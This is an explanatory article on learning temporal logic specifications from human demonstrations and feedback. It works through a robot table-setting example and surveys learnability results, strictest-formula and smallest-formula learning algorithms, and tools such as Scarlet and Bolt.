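# Inferring temporal logic specifications from human demonstrations and feedback

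## Temporal rules, demonstrations and feedback

Specification inference recovers a rule about behaviour over time from evidence that a person can give without writing the rule down. The person may perform the task a few times, judge someone else's attempt, or answer questions. A program, called the learner, then searches for a formula that accounts for this evidence. The formula is written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid the vase" or "do not place the bowl until the plate is down". Planning software can use the formula as its goal, monitoring software can check a running system against it, and a person who knows the notation can read it to see what the machine will aim for.

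Most of the research comes from robotics and from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Verification tools need a specification before they can check anything. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe writing specifications as tedious, error-prone and largely manual, and as a major bottleneck for the field.

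### A robot that sets a table

Suppose a robot has to put a plate and a bowl on a table where a centrepiece already stands. Three basic statements describe the situation at any moment:

- p: the plate is in its place
- b: the bowl is in its place
- t: the robot's arm touches the centrepiece

The person wants both pieces on the table, the plate before the bowl, and the centrepiece left alone. In temporal logic this is

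G¬t ∧ F p ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p)

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", G "always", F "eventually" and U "until". Read from the left: the arm never touches the centrepiece, the plate is in place at some point, so is the bowl, and there is no bowl until there is a plate.

This is a simplified version of a real experiment. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) collected 71 demonstrations from six people, who set a dinner table with up to eight pieces while keeping their wrists clear of a centrepiece. The correct rule there also required placing the large plate, then the small plate, then the bowl.

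Statements like p, b and t are atomic propositions, each true or false at every time step. A robot's sensors measure joint angles and object positions, and a labelling function L maps each such raw state to the set of propositions that hold in it. Shah and colleagues defined their labelling function on motion-capture data. The proposition for a piece was true when the piece lay within a set tolerance of its final position, and another proposition recorded whether either wrist had entered a region around the centrepiece. Applying L at each step of an execution gives a trace, the sequence of sets of true propositions. If the robot waits, places the plate and later places the bowl, the trace is ∅, {p}, {p}, {p, b}.

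Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, add a new entry to the trace only when the set of true propositions changes, and mention sampling at a fixed interval as a common alternative. This choice does not affect the table rule, because dropping consecutive repeated entries does not change the truth value of formulas whose only temporal operators are G, F and U. It matters for formulas with the operator X ("next"). If a robot stays in the kitchen for several seconds and then goes to the meeting room, "After the kitchen, go to the meeting room next" is true when the trace records only changes, but false when it has an entry every second.

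### When a trace satisfies a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the logic of these operators over traces, and LTLf is its version for traces that end. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define truth at step i of a finite trace as follows:

- a proposition is true at i if it belongs to the set at step i;
- ¬φ is true at i if φ is false there, and φ ∧ ψ if both parts are true there;
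- X φ is true at i if there is a step i+1 and φ is true at that step;
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some step j, with j equal to i or later, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.

F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ for ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

The correct trace ∅, {p}, {p}, {p, b}, with steps numbered from 0, satisfies all four parts. G¬t is true because no step contains t. F p and F b are true because step 1 contains p and step 3 contains b. The formula ¬b U p is true with j = 1, because the plate is present at step 1 and the only earlier step, step 0, has no bowl.

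If the robot places the bowl first, the trace is ∅, {b}, {p, b}. The centrepiece is safe and both pieces end up in place, so G¬t, F p and F b are true. But ¬b U p is false because the bowl is already in place at step 1 and the plate only appears at step 2, so the whole rule is false.

In the third trace, the robot touches the centrepiece: ∅, {p}, {p, t}, {p, b}. Both pieces arrive in the right order, but t is in the set at step 2, which makes G¬t false whatever the robot does later.

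F p is redundant in this rule, since ¬b U p can only be true if the plate arrives at some point. The rule also accepts ∅, {p, b}, where both pieces land in the same step, because "until" puts no condition on the bowl at step j itself. (Shah and colleagues word the operator more strictly, so that ¬b must hold at step j too, which rules out this trace.) Specialists sometimes make mistakes with the notation. De Giacomo and Vardi reverse the two arguments of U when they explain it in words, just before giving the correct formal definition. Tumova and colleagues write the instruction to avoid an epoxy floor as ¬G epoxy, which is true of any robot that is off the epoxy even once. The correct formula is G¬epoxy.

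Some formulas mean different things on finite and infinite traces. On an infinite trace, GF b means that the bowl is in place infinitely often, and FG b means that from some point on it stays in place. De Giacomo and Vardi show that the two are equivalent on a finite trace, because each is true exactly when the bowl is in place at the last step. Other patterns keep their meaning, such as G(ψ → F φ), "whenever ψ holds, φ holds then or later". A person's demonstration of a household task ends, so LTLf is the natural choice for it, while infinite traces suit a robot that patrols a building indefinitely.

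### Margins and deadlines

The arm either touches something or doesn't, but a person may care that it stayed well clear. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to real-valued signals. Its basic statements are comparisons of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a function of the state x. Its operators can have time intervals, so G[0,3] means "at all times from 0 to 3 seconds" and F[0,3] means "at some time from 0 to 3 seconds".

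Besides being true or false, an STL formula has a robustness, a number that is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The wider the margin, the larger the number's absolute value. Tumova and colleagues give the rules for computing it. The robustness of a comparison is the value of μ. Negation flips the sign, and a conjunction takes the smaller robustness of its two parts. G takes the minimum over its interval and F takes the maximum. For φ U ψ, each time in the interval gets a value, which is the smaller of ψ's robustness at that time and the lowest robustness of φ up to that time. The formula's robustness is the largest of these values.

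Let d be the distance in centimetres between the arm and the centrepiece, and suppose the whole signal is four readings, 12, 9, 7 and 10, at seconds 0 to 3. The formula G[0,3](d ≥ 5) has margins 7, 4, 2 and 5, so its robustness is the smallest margin, 2. A run with readings 12, 6, 3 and 10 has margins 7, 1, −2 and 5, and its robustness is −2 because the arm was two centimetres too close at second 2.

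Let e be the plate's distance from its place, with readings 30, 12, 0.4 and 0.4. The formula F[0,3](e ≤ 1) has margins −29, −11, 0.6 and 0.6, so its robustness is the largest of these, 0.6. With a one-second deadline, the same motion scores −11. For the first arm path, "keep clear and place the plate within three seconds" scores min(2, 0.6) = 0.6. It would still score 0.6 if the arm stayed twenty centimetres away, because only the smaller value counts. The score also depends on the units, which is harmless when both parts are distances but less so when one formula mixes centimetres and degrees.

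### The world in which the task happens

Some learners use only the traces. Others also need a model of what could have happened instead, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the table example, a state would give the positions of the arm, plate and bowl, an action would be a small movement, and a grip might slip one time in fifty. Textbook MDPs also include a numerical reward for each step. Work on specification inference replaces the reward with the formula and adds the propositions and the labelling function, as Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) do in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*.

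A rule may depend on past events that the current state doesn't record. The table looks the same after the correct trace and the bowl-first trace, so the final state can't distinguish them. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) use a grid world in which a robot that has stepped in water must dry itself before it recharges, so whether the recharging tile is allowed depends on where the robot has been. They give this dependence on history as one reason to infer formulas instead of the step-by-step rewards that most earlier work inferred.

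### What a person can contribute

People can give evidence about a rule in several forms.

- Demonstrations. The person performs the task and tries to do it correctly. If they succeed, every candidate formula that excludes their trace is wrong. A demonstration gives no direct information about which other traces are unacceptable. A model of the world can add some: a long detour around the centrepiece is better evidence of a rule than a straight path that happens to miss it.
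- Accept or reject labels. The person judges a trace, whoever produced it. A rejection eliminates every formula that the trace satisfies, but it does not locate the fault. If the robot puts the bowl down first and also knocks the centrepiece, a bare "no" leaves open which of the two was the problem. The judge need not be able to do the task, and for some tasks nobody could alone. Shah and colleagues took their labels for simulated air-combat exercises, with up to 36 aircraft, from a mission commander who marked each objective as achieved or failed.
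- Comparisons. The person says which of two executions is better. Under a strict yes-or-no rule this helps only when one execution is acceptable and the other is not. If both are fine, the preference must come from something the formula leaves out, such as speed, unless the learner scores executions by their robustness and reads the preference as a statement about margins.
- Corrections. The person changes part of an execution, say by pushing the arm away from the centrepiece. The learner gets two nearly identical traces, the second presumably better, and the difference between them narrows down where the fault lay. It may also reflect taste.
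- Answers to questions. Here the learner chooses what to ask. A membership query asks for a label on one particular trace, which the learner can pick because its remaining candidates disagree about it. An equivalence query presents a whole formula and asks whether it is exactly right, with a counterexample if not.

Equivalence queries are hard to answer for someone who chose the method because they could not write formulas. For this reason, *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) does not use them. Its learner asks for labels and for plain-language remarks, such as that an object should be delivered after a pickup. Ordinary users could plausibly provide these, but the experiments used a simulated teacher.

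### The problem stated formally

The learner receives a finite set of propositions with a labelling function, evidence D (traces, with labels where the person gave them), a class Φ of candidate formulas, and sometimes a model M of the world. It returns either one formula from Φ or a probability distribution over Φ.

Versions of this framework differ in their inputs and outputs. In the standard version, which Neider and Roy survey, D consists of positive and negative traces, there is no M, and the output is the smallest formula that is true of all the positive traces and none of the negative ones. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues include M and look for the most probable formula given M and the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues start from a prior distribution over formulas and update it with the evidence. The resulting distribution provides a measure of confidence when the program judges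 a new execution.

The class Φ is important because it limits which specifications must be searched. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a specification as the set of traces that count as correct, and there are far too many such sets to search them all. Three propositions can be true or false in 8 combinations at each step, which gives 4,096 traces of four steps and 2^4,096 possible specifications over them.

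Shah and colleagues reduce the number of candidate formulas with a template of "always" clauses, "eventually" clauses and ordering clauses. In the table example, without the extra propositions that mark which pieces a given meal requires, the learner chooses whether to include G¬t (2 ways), which of F p and F b to include (4 ways), and whether to require plate first, bowl first or no order (3 ways). That makes 24 formulas, of which 16 differ in meaning. With eight pieces and any partial order among them, the same calculation gives about 220 billion combinations. Shah and colleagues restrict the orders further, to chains and tree-like structures.

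### What the given propositions hide

Nearly all of these methods assume that somebody has already supplied the right propositions and a labelling function that computes them. Shah and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and also assume that the learner is told which propositions are candidates for "always" and which stand for subtasks to complete, so inference only has to pick the correct subsets. In the table example, whoever defined p, b and t had already worked out that plates, bowls and the centrepiece were what mattered. If the person also minds the plate lying upside down, no formula over p, b and t can express that preference, so the learner cannot infer it from any number of demonstrations.

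The labelling function also depends on human choices. In the real experiment, "touches the centrepiece" meant that a wrist was inside a region whose bounds the experimenters set. With a larger region, some careful demonstrations would count as violations. Methods for STL can learn some of these thresholds from data, but someone still has to choose which quantities to measure.

Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) point out in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* that earlier work on noise mostly dealt with wrong labels on correctly recorded traces, whereas faulty sensors and lost data corrupt the traces themselves. For each recorded trace, they require the formula to fit at least one trace that differs from it in at most k proposition values.

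A single missed detection can make a correct demonstration look like a violation. The bowl-first trace ∅, {b}, {p, b} has nine proposition values, so with k = 1 there are ten traces to consider, including the original. Three of them satisfy the table rule: one where the plate was already there at step 0, one where it arrived with the bowl at step 1, and one where the bowl was not yet there at step 1. The method of Fahim and colleagues needs the bound k in advance, and with a generous k nearly any record becomes compatible with nearly any rule.

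### From program verification to human demonstrations

Temporal logic entered computer science as a tool for reasoning about programs. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) proposed a single approach to verifying sequential and parallel programs, based on the time dependence of events and partly adapted from tense logic, the logic of past and future. In this approach, an engineer writes the formula and the computer checks the program against it.

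Specification mining looks for formulas that describe a system's recorded behavior. Texada, a tool that Lemieux and colleagues published in 2015, takes a formula template from the user and returns the instances that hold in a software log. Other groups did the same for continuous signals, including Jin and colleagues, who mined the requirements of closed-loop control systems. These methods do not have to infer intent, because a log is not produced by someone pursuing a goal.

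In 2017, Kasenberg and Scheutz looked for short formulas that an agent's observed behaviour in an MDP satisfies and random behaviour would not. They measured a violation by the number of time steps that would have to be skipped for the trace to comply, and tested the method on two small simulated domains. The same year, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimated how probable it was that a demonstrator had been trying to satisfy each specification. In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues introduced the model that their later dinner-table paper extends, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. The model returned a distribution over formulas and learned only from acceptable demonstrations, such as correctly set tables.

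## Why good demonstrations alone do not settle the rule

The formula "true" accepts every trace, so it fits any set of correct demonstrations, and it is about as short as a formula can be. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) describes how to compute a smallest formula consistent with labelled examples. Only the negative examples rule out "true" as the answer, and a person who performs the task correctly every time supplies none.

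### Three demonstrations in the same order

Suppose the person lays the table three times, and the recording has four steps each time:

- ∅, {p}, {p}, {p, b}
- ∅, ∅, {p}, {p, b}
- ∅, {p}, {p, b}, {p, b}

The plate goes down first in all three. The table lists some formulas that fit and how many four-step traces over p, b and t each one accepts.

| Formula | What it requires | Traces accepted, of 4,096 |
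|---|---|---|
| true | nothing | 4,096 |
| F p | the plate arrives | 3,840 |
| F p ∧ F b | both pieces arrive, in any order | 3,600 |
| ¬b U p | the plate arrives, with no bowl before it | 2,720 |
| F b ∧ (¬b U p) | both arrive, no bowl before the plate | 2,480 |
| G¬t | the arm never touches the centrepiece | 256 |
| G¬t ∧ F p ∧ F b | both arrive, no contact | 225 |
| G¬t ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p) | the rule the person has in mind | 155 |
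| a formula that spells out the three traces | an exact repeat of one demonstration | 3 |

A formula φ implies ψ if every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, so φ is at least as strict as ψ. Every formula implies "true", and the formula that accepts only the three demonstrated traces implies every formula that fits them. Between these extremes, sometimes neither of two formulas implies the other. For example, F p ∧ F b accepts a run that places the bowl first, which ¬b U p rejects, while ¬b U p accepts a run that places the plate but no bowl, which F p ∧ F b rejects. The intended rule implies every formula above it in the table, and the demonstrations fit all of them equally well. The demonstrations also fit coincidences such as "the plate is not in place at the start" and "there is no bowl in the first two steps".

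Now suppose that the person doesn't care about the order and picks it each time by tossing a fair coin. Three plate-first runs then have probability (1/2)³ = 1/8. Ten would have probability 1/1,024, so repetition is evidence against coin-tossing. But someone who always takes the plate first because the plates are in the nearer cupboard would produce these runs with probability 1, and so would someone who believes the order is compulsory. Because the runs are equally probable under both explanations, repeating them can't show whether the order is a habit or a rule.

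Some learners assume that people draw their demonstrations evenly from the acceptable traces, so a narrow rule explains a repeated pattern better than a broad one (the size principle). Others score a formula higher if random actions would seldom satisfy it, that is, if its random satisfaction rate is low. With either method, the cupboard habit still looks like a rule.

### Gold's theorem and the classes that escape it

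E. Mark Gold formalized the general problem in 1967, partly with children's language learning in mind. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys his model and later work. A language is a set of strings, just as a specification is a set of traces. The learner receives an endless sequence that contains every string of the language at least once, in any order, and nothing else. It guesses a description of the language after each string, and succeeds if its guesses settle on a correct one after finitely many changes, though it need not detect when this has happened. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class.

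Gold proved that no class containing all finite languages and at least one infinite language is learnable in the limit from positive examples alone. Suppose a learner succeeds on every finite set of traces, and the true specification is an infinite one such as "the arm never touches the centrepiece". A teacher can repeat one trace from that specification until the learner guesses the set containing only that trace, then add a second trace and repeat both until it guesses the set of two, and so on through the whole specification. The resulting sequence contains every trace that avoids contact, so it is a legitimate presentation of the infinite rule, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

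LTLf formulas can describe any finite set of traces and many infinite sets, so the theorem applies to them. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues acknowledge this in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022).

Some smaller classes are learnable. The class of all finite languages, with no infinite ones, is learnable because the learner can guess the set of strings seen so far. A class is also learnable if each string belongs to only finitely many of its languages, a condition called finite thickness. Lange and colleagues give a weaker sufficient condition, finite elasticity, which rules out any infinite sequence of strings and languages in which each language contains all the earlier strings but not the next one. A small change to a class can determine whether it is learnable. Dana Angluin studied expressions that build strings by joining and repeating parts. The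 resulting class is learnable if "repeat" means one or more times, but not if it means zero or more times and the alphabet has at least two letters.

Angluin also found that in every learnable class, each language L has a telltale, a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen the telltale, it can safely guess L, since no stricter candidate fits the data. The learner also needs a procedure for listing the telltales. In the table example, if the class is the template's 16 distinct formulas, a telltale for "both pieces, any order" must include a run with the bowl first, because otherwise the plate-first rule would still fit. Demonstrations can therefore identify a loose rule only if they show each freedom it allows.

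Limiting formula size also avoids Gold's theorem. With finitely many propositions, there are only finitely many formulas of, say, ten subformulas or fewer, and any finite class has finite thickness. But the learning guarantee requires a sequence that eventually includes every acceptable trace. Three demonstrations do not meet this condition, and neither do three thousand from someone who never puts the bowl down first. Many formulas within the limit, including "true", will fit the demonstrations, so the limit alone does not select one.

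Negative labels help, but they often still don't settle the rule. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) studies when finitely many labelled finite traces leave only one formula, up to equivalence, in a given fragment of LTL. For most fragments, no finite set of examples does. For instance, F p ("the plate eventually arrives") and "the plate arrives within n steps" agree on every example if n is at least the length of the longest trace. The answer also depends on which operators the learner may use. Three examples are enough to identify p ∧ X p among formulas built from X and ∧, but if the learner may also use ∨, (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits the same three.

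### Choosing the strictest formula that fits

Correct demonstrations alone can expose a guess that is too strict, but not one that is too loose. If the learner guesses "any order" and the true rule is plate first, every later demonstration will satisfy the guess. If it guesses plate first and the order is free, a single bowl-first demonstration refutes the guess. For this reason, the subset principle, which Lange and colleagues trace to several authors, is to guess the smallest language, by set inclusion, that fits the data.

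Applied without limits, the principle returns the demonstrations themselves. Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko proposed in 2018 to combine it with a size bound, for deterministic finite automata (machines with finitely many states that read a trace step by step and accept or reject it at the end). Roy and colleagues extend the idea to LTLf. Given a finite set P of positive traces and a bound n, they look for a formula φ such that

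- every trace in P satisfies φ;
- φ has at most n distinct subformulas;
- no other formula that meets these two conditions is strictly stricter than φ.

Because implication is a partial order, several formulas can qualify, and their algorithms return one of them.

Their faster algorithm for LTLf, which they call semi-symbolic, starts with φ = true and an empty list N of forbidden traces. A constraint solver searches for a formula φ′ within the bound that accepts all of P, rejects everything in N, and rejects at least one trace that φ accepts. If φ′ implies φ, it is strictly stronger and replaces φ. Otherwise φ′ accepts some trace that φ rejects, and the algorithm adds that trace to N. The search stops when the solver finds no further φ′.

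Say φ is currently F p ∧ F b and the solver proposes ¬b U p. The proposal is not stricter, since it accepts ∅, {p}, where the bowl never arrives. That trace goes into N, which excludes ¬b U p but leaves F b ∧ (¬b U p) available. No person has judged the trace ∅, {p}. Forbidding it is still sound, because any formula stricter than φ rejects it as well. (The published pseudocode has φ and φ′ the wrong way round at this step. A trace that φ′ already rejects could not exclude φ′.)

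The other LTLf algorithm is purely counterexample-guided. Its solver receives only P, N and a list of discarded formulas, so it also proposes formulas that are equivalent to φ or looser, and the algorithm must then compare each proposal with φ. For automata, where checking inclusion is easier, Roy and colleagues encode the whole comparison as a Boolean formula and need no invented traces. On 28 random automata, their method took about a seventh as many iterations as Avellaneda and Petrenko's, in roughly the same running time.

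Roy and colleagues tested their LTLf algorithms on 12 common specification patterns, using 10,000 satisfying traces of length 10 for each and limiting formula size to n = 10. The semi-symbolic algorithm was nearly three times as fast as the counterexample-guided one, and its output implied the true pattern in 5 of the 12 cases, compared with 3 for the other. A formula that is far too strict also passes this test, so the semi-symbolic algorithm recovered at most five patterns exactly. An output that fails the test accepts at least one trace that the true pattern forbids. Two of the patterns, as written, have more than ten subformulas, which may account for some of the failures. To guarantee a strictest formula, the solver has to consider separating traces of up to 2^(2^(n+1)) steps, but the experiments stopped at 8. Roy and colleagues say that with this cap the algorithm no longer solves the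 stated problem, though they consider the formulas good enough in practice.

In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) also ran the method on 10,000 traces from a simulated drone, whose flight policies were trained by reinforcement learning. In 36 seconds it found the formula "either the drone always glides, or it never glides". This is a compact and useful description of the policies, but nothing in the data shows whether anyone wanted the drone to fly that way. The cupboard problem has the same ambiguity, but here there is no person to ask.

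### What the size bound decides

On the three table demonstrations the bound n has a large effect, if one counts distinct subformulas over p, b and t.

With n = 3, G¬t is a possible answer because it has three subformulas (t, ¬t and G¬t) and no stricter formula of that size fits the demonstrations. But it also accepts a robot that leaves the table empty.

The intended rule, G¬t ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p), has ten subformulas, so in this form it needs a bound of at least n = 10. But G¬t ∧ (¬b U (p ∧ X b)) also has ten subformulas, fits all three demonstrations, and is stricter. Roughly, it adds that the plate must still be there just before the bowl lands. The intended rule is therefore not a strictest formula at n = 10, so a correct algorithm can't return it.

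Once n reaches about 30, a formula can spell out the three traces step by step. From then on, the answer is unique up to equivalence, and it rejects a fourth run that differs only by a pause before the plate.

If the bound n is too small, the learned rule permits too much, and if it is too large, the rule only restates the demonstrations. Roy and colleagues leave the choice of n to the user. Positive examples can't determine it, since the formula found at every bound fits them, but a user who has a rough idea of how complicated the rule is can choose reasonably well. For formulas with numerical thresholds, preferring the strictest rule means searching for the tightest thresholds that the data satisfy, which carries similar risks.

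### Which ambiguities matter when the environment changes

Two formulas that fit the same demonstrations may be logically equivalent. For example, F b ∧ (¬b U p) and ¬b U (p ∧ F b) accept exactly the same traces, so choosing between them affects only how easy the rule is to read. Equivalence depends on which traces are allowed. GF b and FG b are equivalent on finite traces but not on infinite ones.

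Other formulas differ only on traces that the environment makes impossible. Let E be the set of traces that can occur, given the robot, the objects and the labelling function. Two formulas are equivalent relative to E if they accept the same members of E. Ten Cate and colleagues use this definition with E as a set of words of certain lengths, and it also applies to physical settings. Suppose placed plates stay put and the robot sets down one piece at a time. Then adding "the plate must still be there just before the bowl lands" to "plate before bowl" doesn't change which traces in E are accepted, so no demonstration in that room can separate the two rules, however many the person gives. The learner's choice between them has no effect until someone clears the plate away halfway through, or a two-armed robot sets down both pieces at once. If the centrepiece was out of reach during the demonstrations,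 G¬t was equivalent to "true" relative to E, and omitting it would cause no errors until the centrepiece was moved closer.

Finally, candidate formulas may disagree on possible traces that nobody has demonstrated, such as a bowl-first run. This ambiguity matters in the original environment once a planner finds that going bowl-first is quicker. It is also the easiest to remove, since it takes only one bowl-first demonstration or one label on a distinguishing trace (one on which the candidates disagree).

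Choosing the strictest formula gives some protection when the environment changes, because it tends to keep prohibitions like G¬t that the old environment never tested. But it also keeps accidental features of the demonstrations. All three began with an empty table, so if the size bound is large enough, the learned rule will include "the plate is not in place at the start", and no plan can satisfy that rule in a kitchen where the plate is already out.

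## Finding the shortest formula that fits labelled behaviour, and why it is hard

Once the data include rejected traces, the formula "true" no longer fits them, so learners can prefer small formulas instead of strict ones. Given a set P of accepted traces and a disjoint set N of rejected ones, the learner returns a smallest LTL formula that accepts every trace in P and none in N.

Some researchers measure a formula's size by the number of distinct subformulas, and others by the number of nodes in its syntax tree. The formula ¬b U (p ∧ X b) has size six by the first measure and seven by the second, because b occurs twice.

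Finding a formula that fits the labelled traces is easy if the formula can be any size. An algorithm can compare each accepted trace with each rejected one, find the first step at which they differ, and describe that step with a string of X operators. For example, the runs ∅, {p}, {p}, {p, b} and ∅, {b}, {p, b} first differ at step 1, so X(p ∧ ¬b) separates them. Joining these descriptions with "and" over the rejected traces, and then with "or" over the accepted ones, always gives a formula that fits. Neider and Gavran reject this solution because it only lists differences between the examples, and because people find small formulas easier to understand.

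### Turning the search into a Boolean puzzle

Neider and Gavran fix a size n and write a large Boolean formula that has a solution exactly when some LTL formula with n subformulas fits the data. They give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false values that make a Boolean formula true. If there is no solution, they raise n by one and repeat. The loop must end because the trivial formula above fits the data and has finite size.

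The unknown LTL formula is a graph with nodes 1 to n, one for each distinct subformula. Node n is the whole formula, and every node has a higher number than its children. The Boolean variables are:

- x(i, λ): node i carries the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator;
- l(i, j) and r(i, j): node j is the left or the right child of node i;
- y(i, s), separately for each trace: the subformula at node i is true at step s of that trace.

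One group of constraints makes the x, l and r variables describe a proper formula. Each node has exactly one label, each node above node 1 has exactly one left and one right child (which the encoding ignores where the operator doesn't need them), and node 1 is a proposition. Another group defines the y variables. If node i is labelled ¬ and its child is node j, then y(i, s) must be the opposite of y(j, s) at every step. If node i is labelled X, then y(i, s) must equal y(j, s+1), except at the last step of a finite trace, where y(i, s) is false. The value y(n, 0) must be true for every accepted trace and false for every rejected one. Neider and Gavran wrote the encoding for infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, and note that it adapts easily to finite ones.

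For the two table runs above, n = 1 fails. The only node would have to be p, b or t, and none of these is true at step 0 of the accepted run. With n = 2 there are 38 variables, and the solver finds this solution:

| Node | Accepted run ∅, {p}, {p}, {p, b} | Rejected run ∅, {b}, {p, b} |
|---|---|---|
| 1: p | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 2: X p | **1** 1 1 0 | **0** 1 0 |

The bold entries are the values at step 0, which must be 1 and 0. So the smallest formula is X p, which means "the plate is in place at step 1". It fits the data but has little to do with what the person wants.

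More data help, though slowly. The other two demonstrations from the previous section are ∅, ∅, {p}, {p, b} and ∅, {p}, {p, b}, {p, b}. With these added to P, X p fails and the smallest answer has size three: X¬b, "there is no bowl at step 1". Suppose the person now also rejects ∅, ∅, {b}, {p, b}, a slower bowl-first run. Then no formula of size three fits, and at least three formulas of size four do:

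- ¬b U p, the ordering clause of the intended rule;
- G(b → p), "whenever the bowl is there, so is the plate", which also accepts a robot that never moves;
- F(p ∧ X p), "the plate is in place for two steps in a row", which has nothing to do with order.

Neider and Gavran's algorithm does not rank formulas of equal size, so it could return any of these. The solver can produce further solutions on request, which at least reveals the tie. All three formulas lack the clauses F b and G¬t, because both rejected runs end with the bowl in place and neither touches the centrepiece. A smallest formula includes a prohibition only if it is needed to exclude a rejected trace. Strictest-formula methods tend to do the opposite.

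The encoding grows with the square of the trace length or worse, and with the cube of n. Neider and Gavran tested it on 192 synthetic samples of 50 to 5,000 traces, generated from nine common specification patterns. The SAT method often ran out of time on samples of more than about 2,000 traces. Their alternative runs the SAT method on small subsets of the traces and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree, which classifies traces by a series of yes-or-no tests. With subsets of three traces from each class, it finished all 192 samples, averaging 21 seconds each. About 70% of the combined formulas were the same size as the true minimum, but the average was 1.41 times the minimum, and a few formulas were four times as large.

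A user with prior knowledge can also speed up the search by adding constraints on the x, l and r variables. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) fixes the temporal operators in advance, so the solver only has to fill in the propositional parts. This works because GR(1) formulas have an assume–guarantee shape (if the environment behaves in a certain way, the system must do certain things). The paper also describes an earlier tool, LTLSketcher, in which the user writes a formula and leaves parts of it blank.

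### Searching formulas from small to large

A learner can also skip the solver and try formulas in order of size. It starts with the propositions, builds all formulas of size two from them, then size three, and tests each one on the traces. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this search for graphics processors that Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger published in 2024. This version stores the truth values of each formula as strings of bits, like the rows in the table above. The row for X p is then the row for p shifted one place to the left, which a processor can do in a single operation.

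The search also discards formulas that have the same values on the traces as one it has already kept. On the two table runs, F p and F b both have the rows 1111 and 111, so the program keeps only one of them. This doesn't prevent it from finding a solution, since replacing F b with F p in a larger formula leaves the formula's values on these traces unchanged. But "the plate arrives" and "the bowl arrives" are different requirements, and the program can't offer a person both as alternatives if it has kept only one.

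Even with these savings, there are too many formulas beyond about size eight to enumerate them all in practice. Researchers have found two main ways to handle larger formulas.

Scarlet, a tool that Raha, Roy, Fijalkow and Neider published in 2022, searches only a fragment of LTL. Formulas in this fragment describe what must hold at successive moments, linked by X and F, and combine these descriptions with "and" and "or". Scarlet is an anytime algorithm that outputs a formula as soon as it finds one that fits, then keeps looking for smaller ones, so the user can stop it at any point. If it runs to the end, its last formula is the smallest in the fragment that fits, though a smaller one may exist outside the fragment. According to Bathie and colleagues, Scarlet can't reliably learn formulas larger than size 15.

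Bolt, a tool by Bathie and colleagues, enumerates all formulas up to a fixed size and then combines them using only ∧ and ∨. When combining formulas, it uses only the set of traces each one accepts. Suppose the person accepts the three demonstrations and rejects the two bowl-first runs and one run in which the arm touches the centrepiece. ¬b U p rules out the bowl-first runs and G¬t rules out the run with contact, so their conjunction accepts the three demonstrations and rejects the other three runs. Its syntax tree has eight nodes, but Bolt only needs to enumerate formulas up to size four to find it.

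Bathie and colleagues call this step Boolean Set Cover. A solution exists if, for every pair of an accepted and a rejected trace, some enumerated formula is true of the accepted one and false of the rejected one, which is quick to check. Finding the smallest combination is hard, so Bolt approximates. It drops a formula if another of the same size or smaller correctly classifies at least the same traces, and at each size it keeps only a fixed number of the best combinations. If this fails, it splits P or N in half, solves the two parts separately and joins the results. Bolt therefore finds a solution whenever the enumerated formulas allow one, but it may not be the smallest.

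Bathie and colleagues compared the tools on 15,595 tasks from ten families. Each task had 5, 20 or 100 traces per class, with 16, 32 or 64 steps per trace. Each tool had 60 seconds per task.

| Tasks | Number | Scarlet solved | Bolt solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All families | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |
| Nested "until" formulas, a₀ U (a₁ U (a₂ …)) | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| Several things must happen, F a₀ ∧ F a₁ ∧ … | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
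| One accepted trace, many slightly altered rejected ones | 500 | 3 | 304 |

Bolt was more than 100 times as fast on over 70% of the benchmarks, and its formulas were at least as small in 98% of cases. Scarlet did better on the family of benchmarks where several things must happen in any order, as in "put all the pieces on the table". On the 11,038 tasks the graphics-processor search could accept, it solved 10,948 and Bolt solved 10,259, in about the same average time. However, the graphics-processor search can't handle traces of 64 steps or more.

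These experiments measure speed and size, but not how often a tool recovers the formula that generated the traces, which is what a person who labels runs would care about. A fast learner is still useful to that person because interactive methods run one repeatedly. Roy and Huang, for example, built their question-asking learner with both a SAT-based and an enumeration-based search. Neider and Roy also list two learners that use graph neural networks, but neither guarantees that its formula fits the examples.

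### Wrong labels

All the methods so far require the formula to fit every label, so one mistaken label can make them go badly wrong. Gaglione and colleagues relax this requirement in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021). They define a formula's loss as the fraction of traces it misclassifies, and look for the smallest formula whose loss is at most a threshold κ the user sets.

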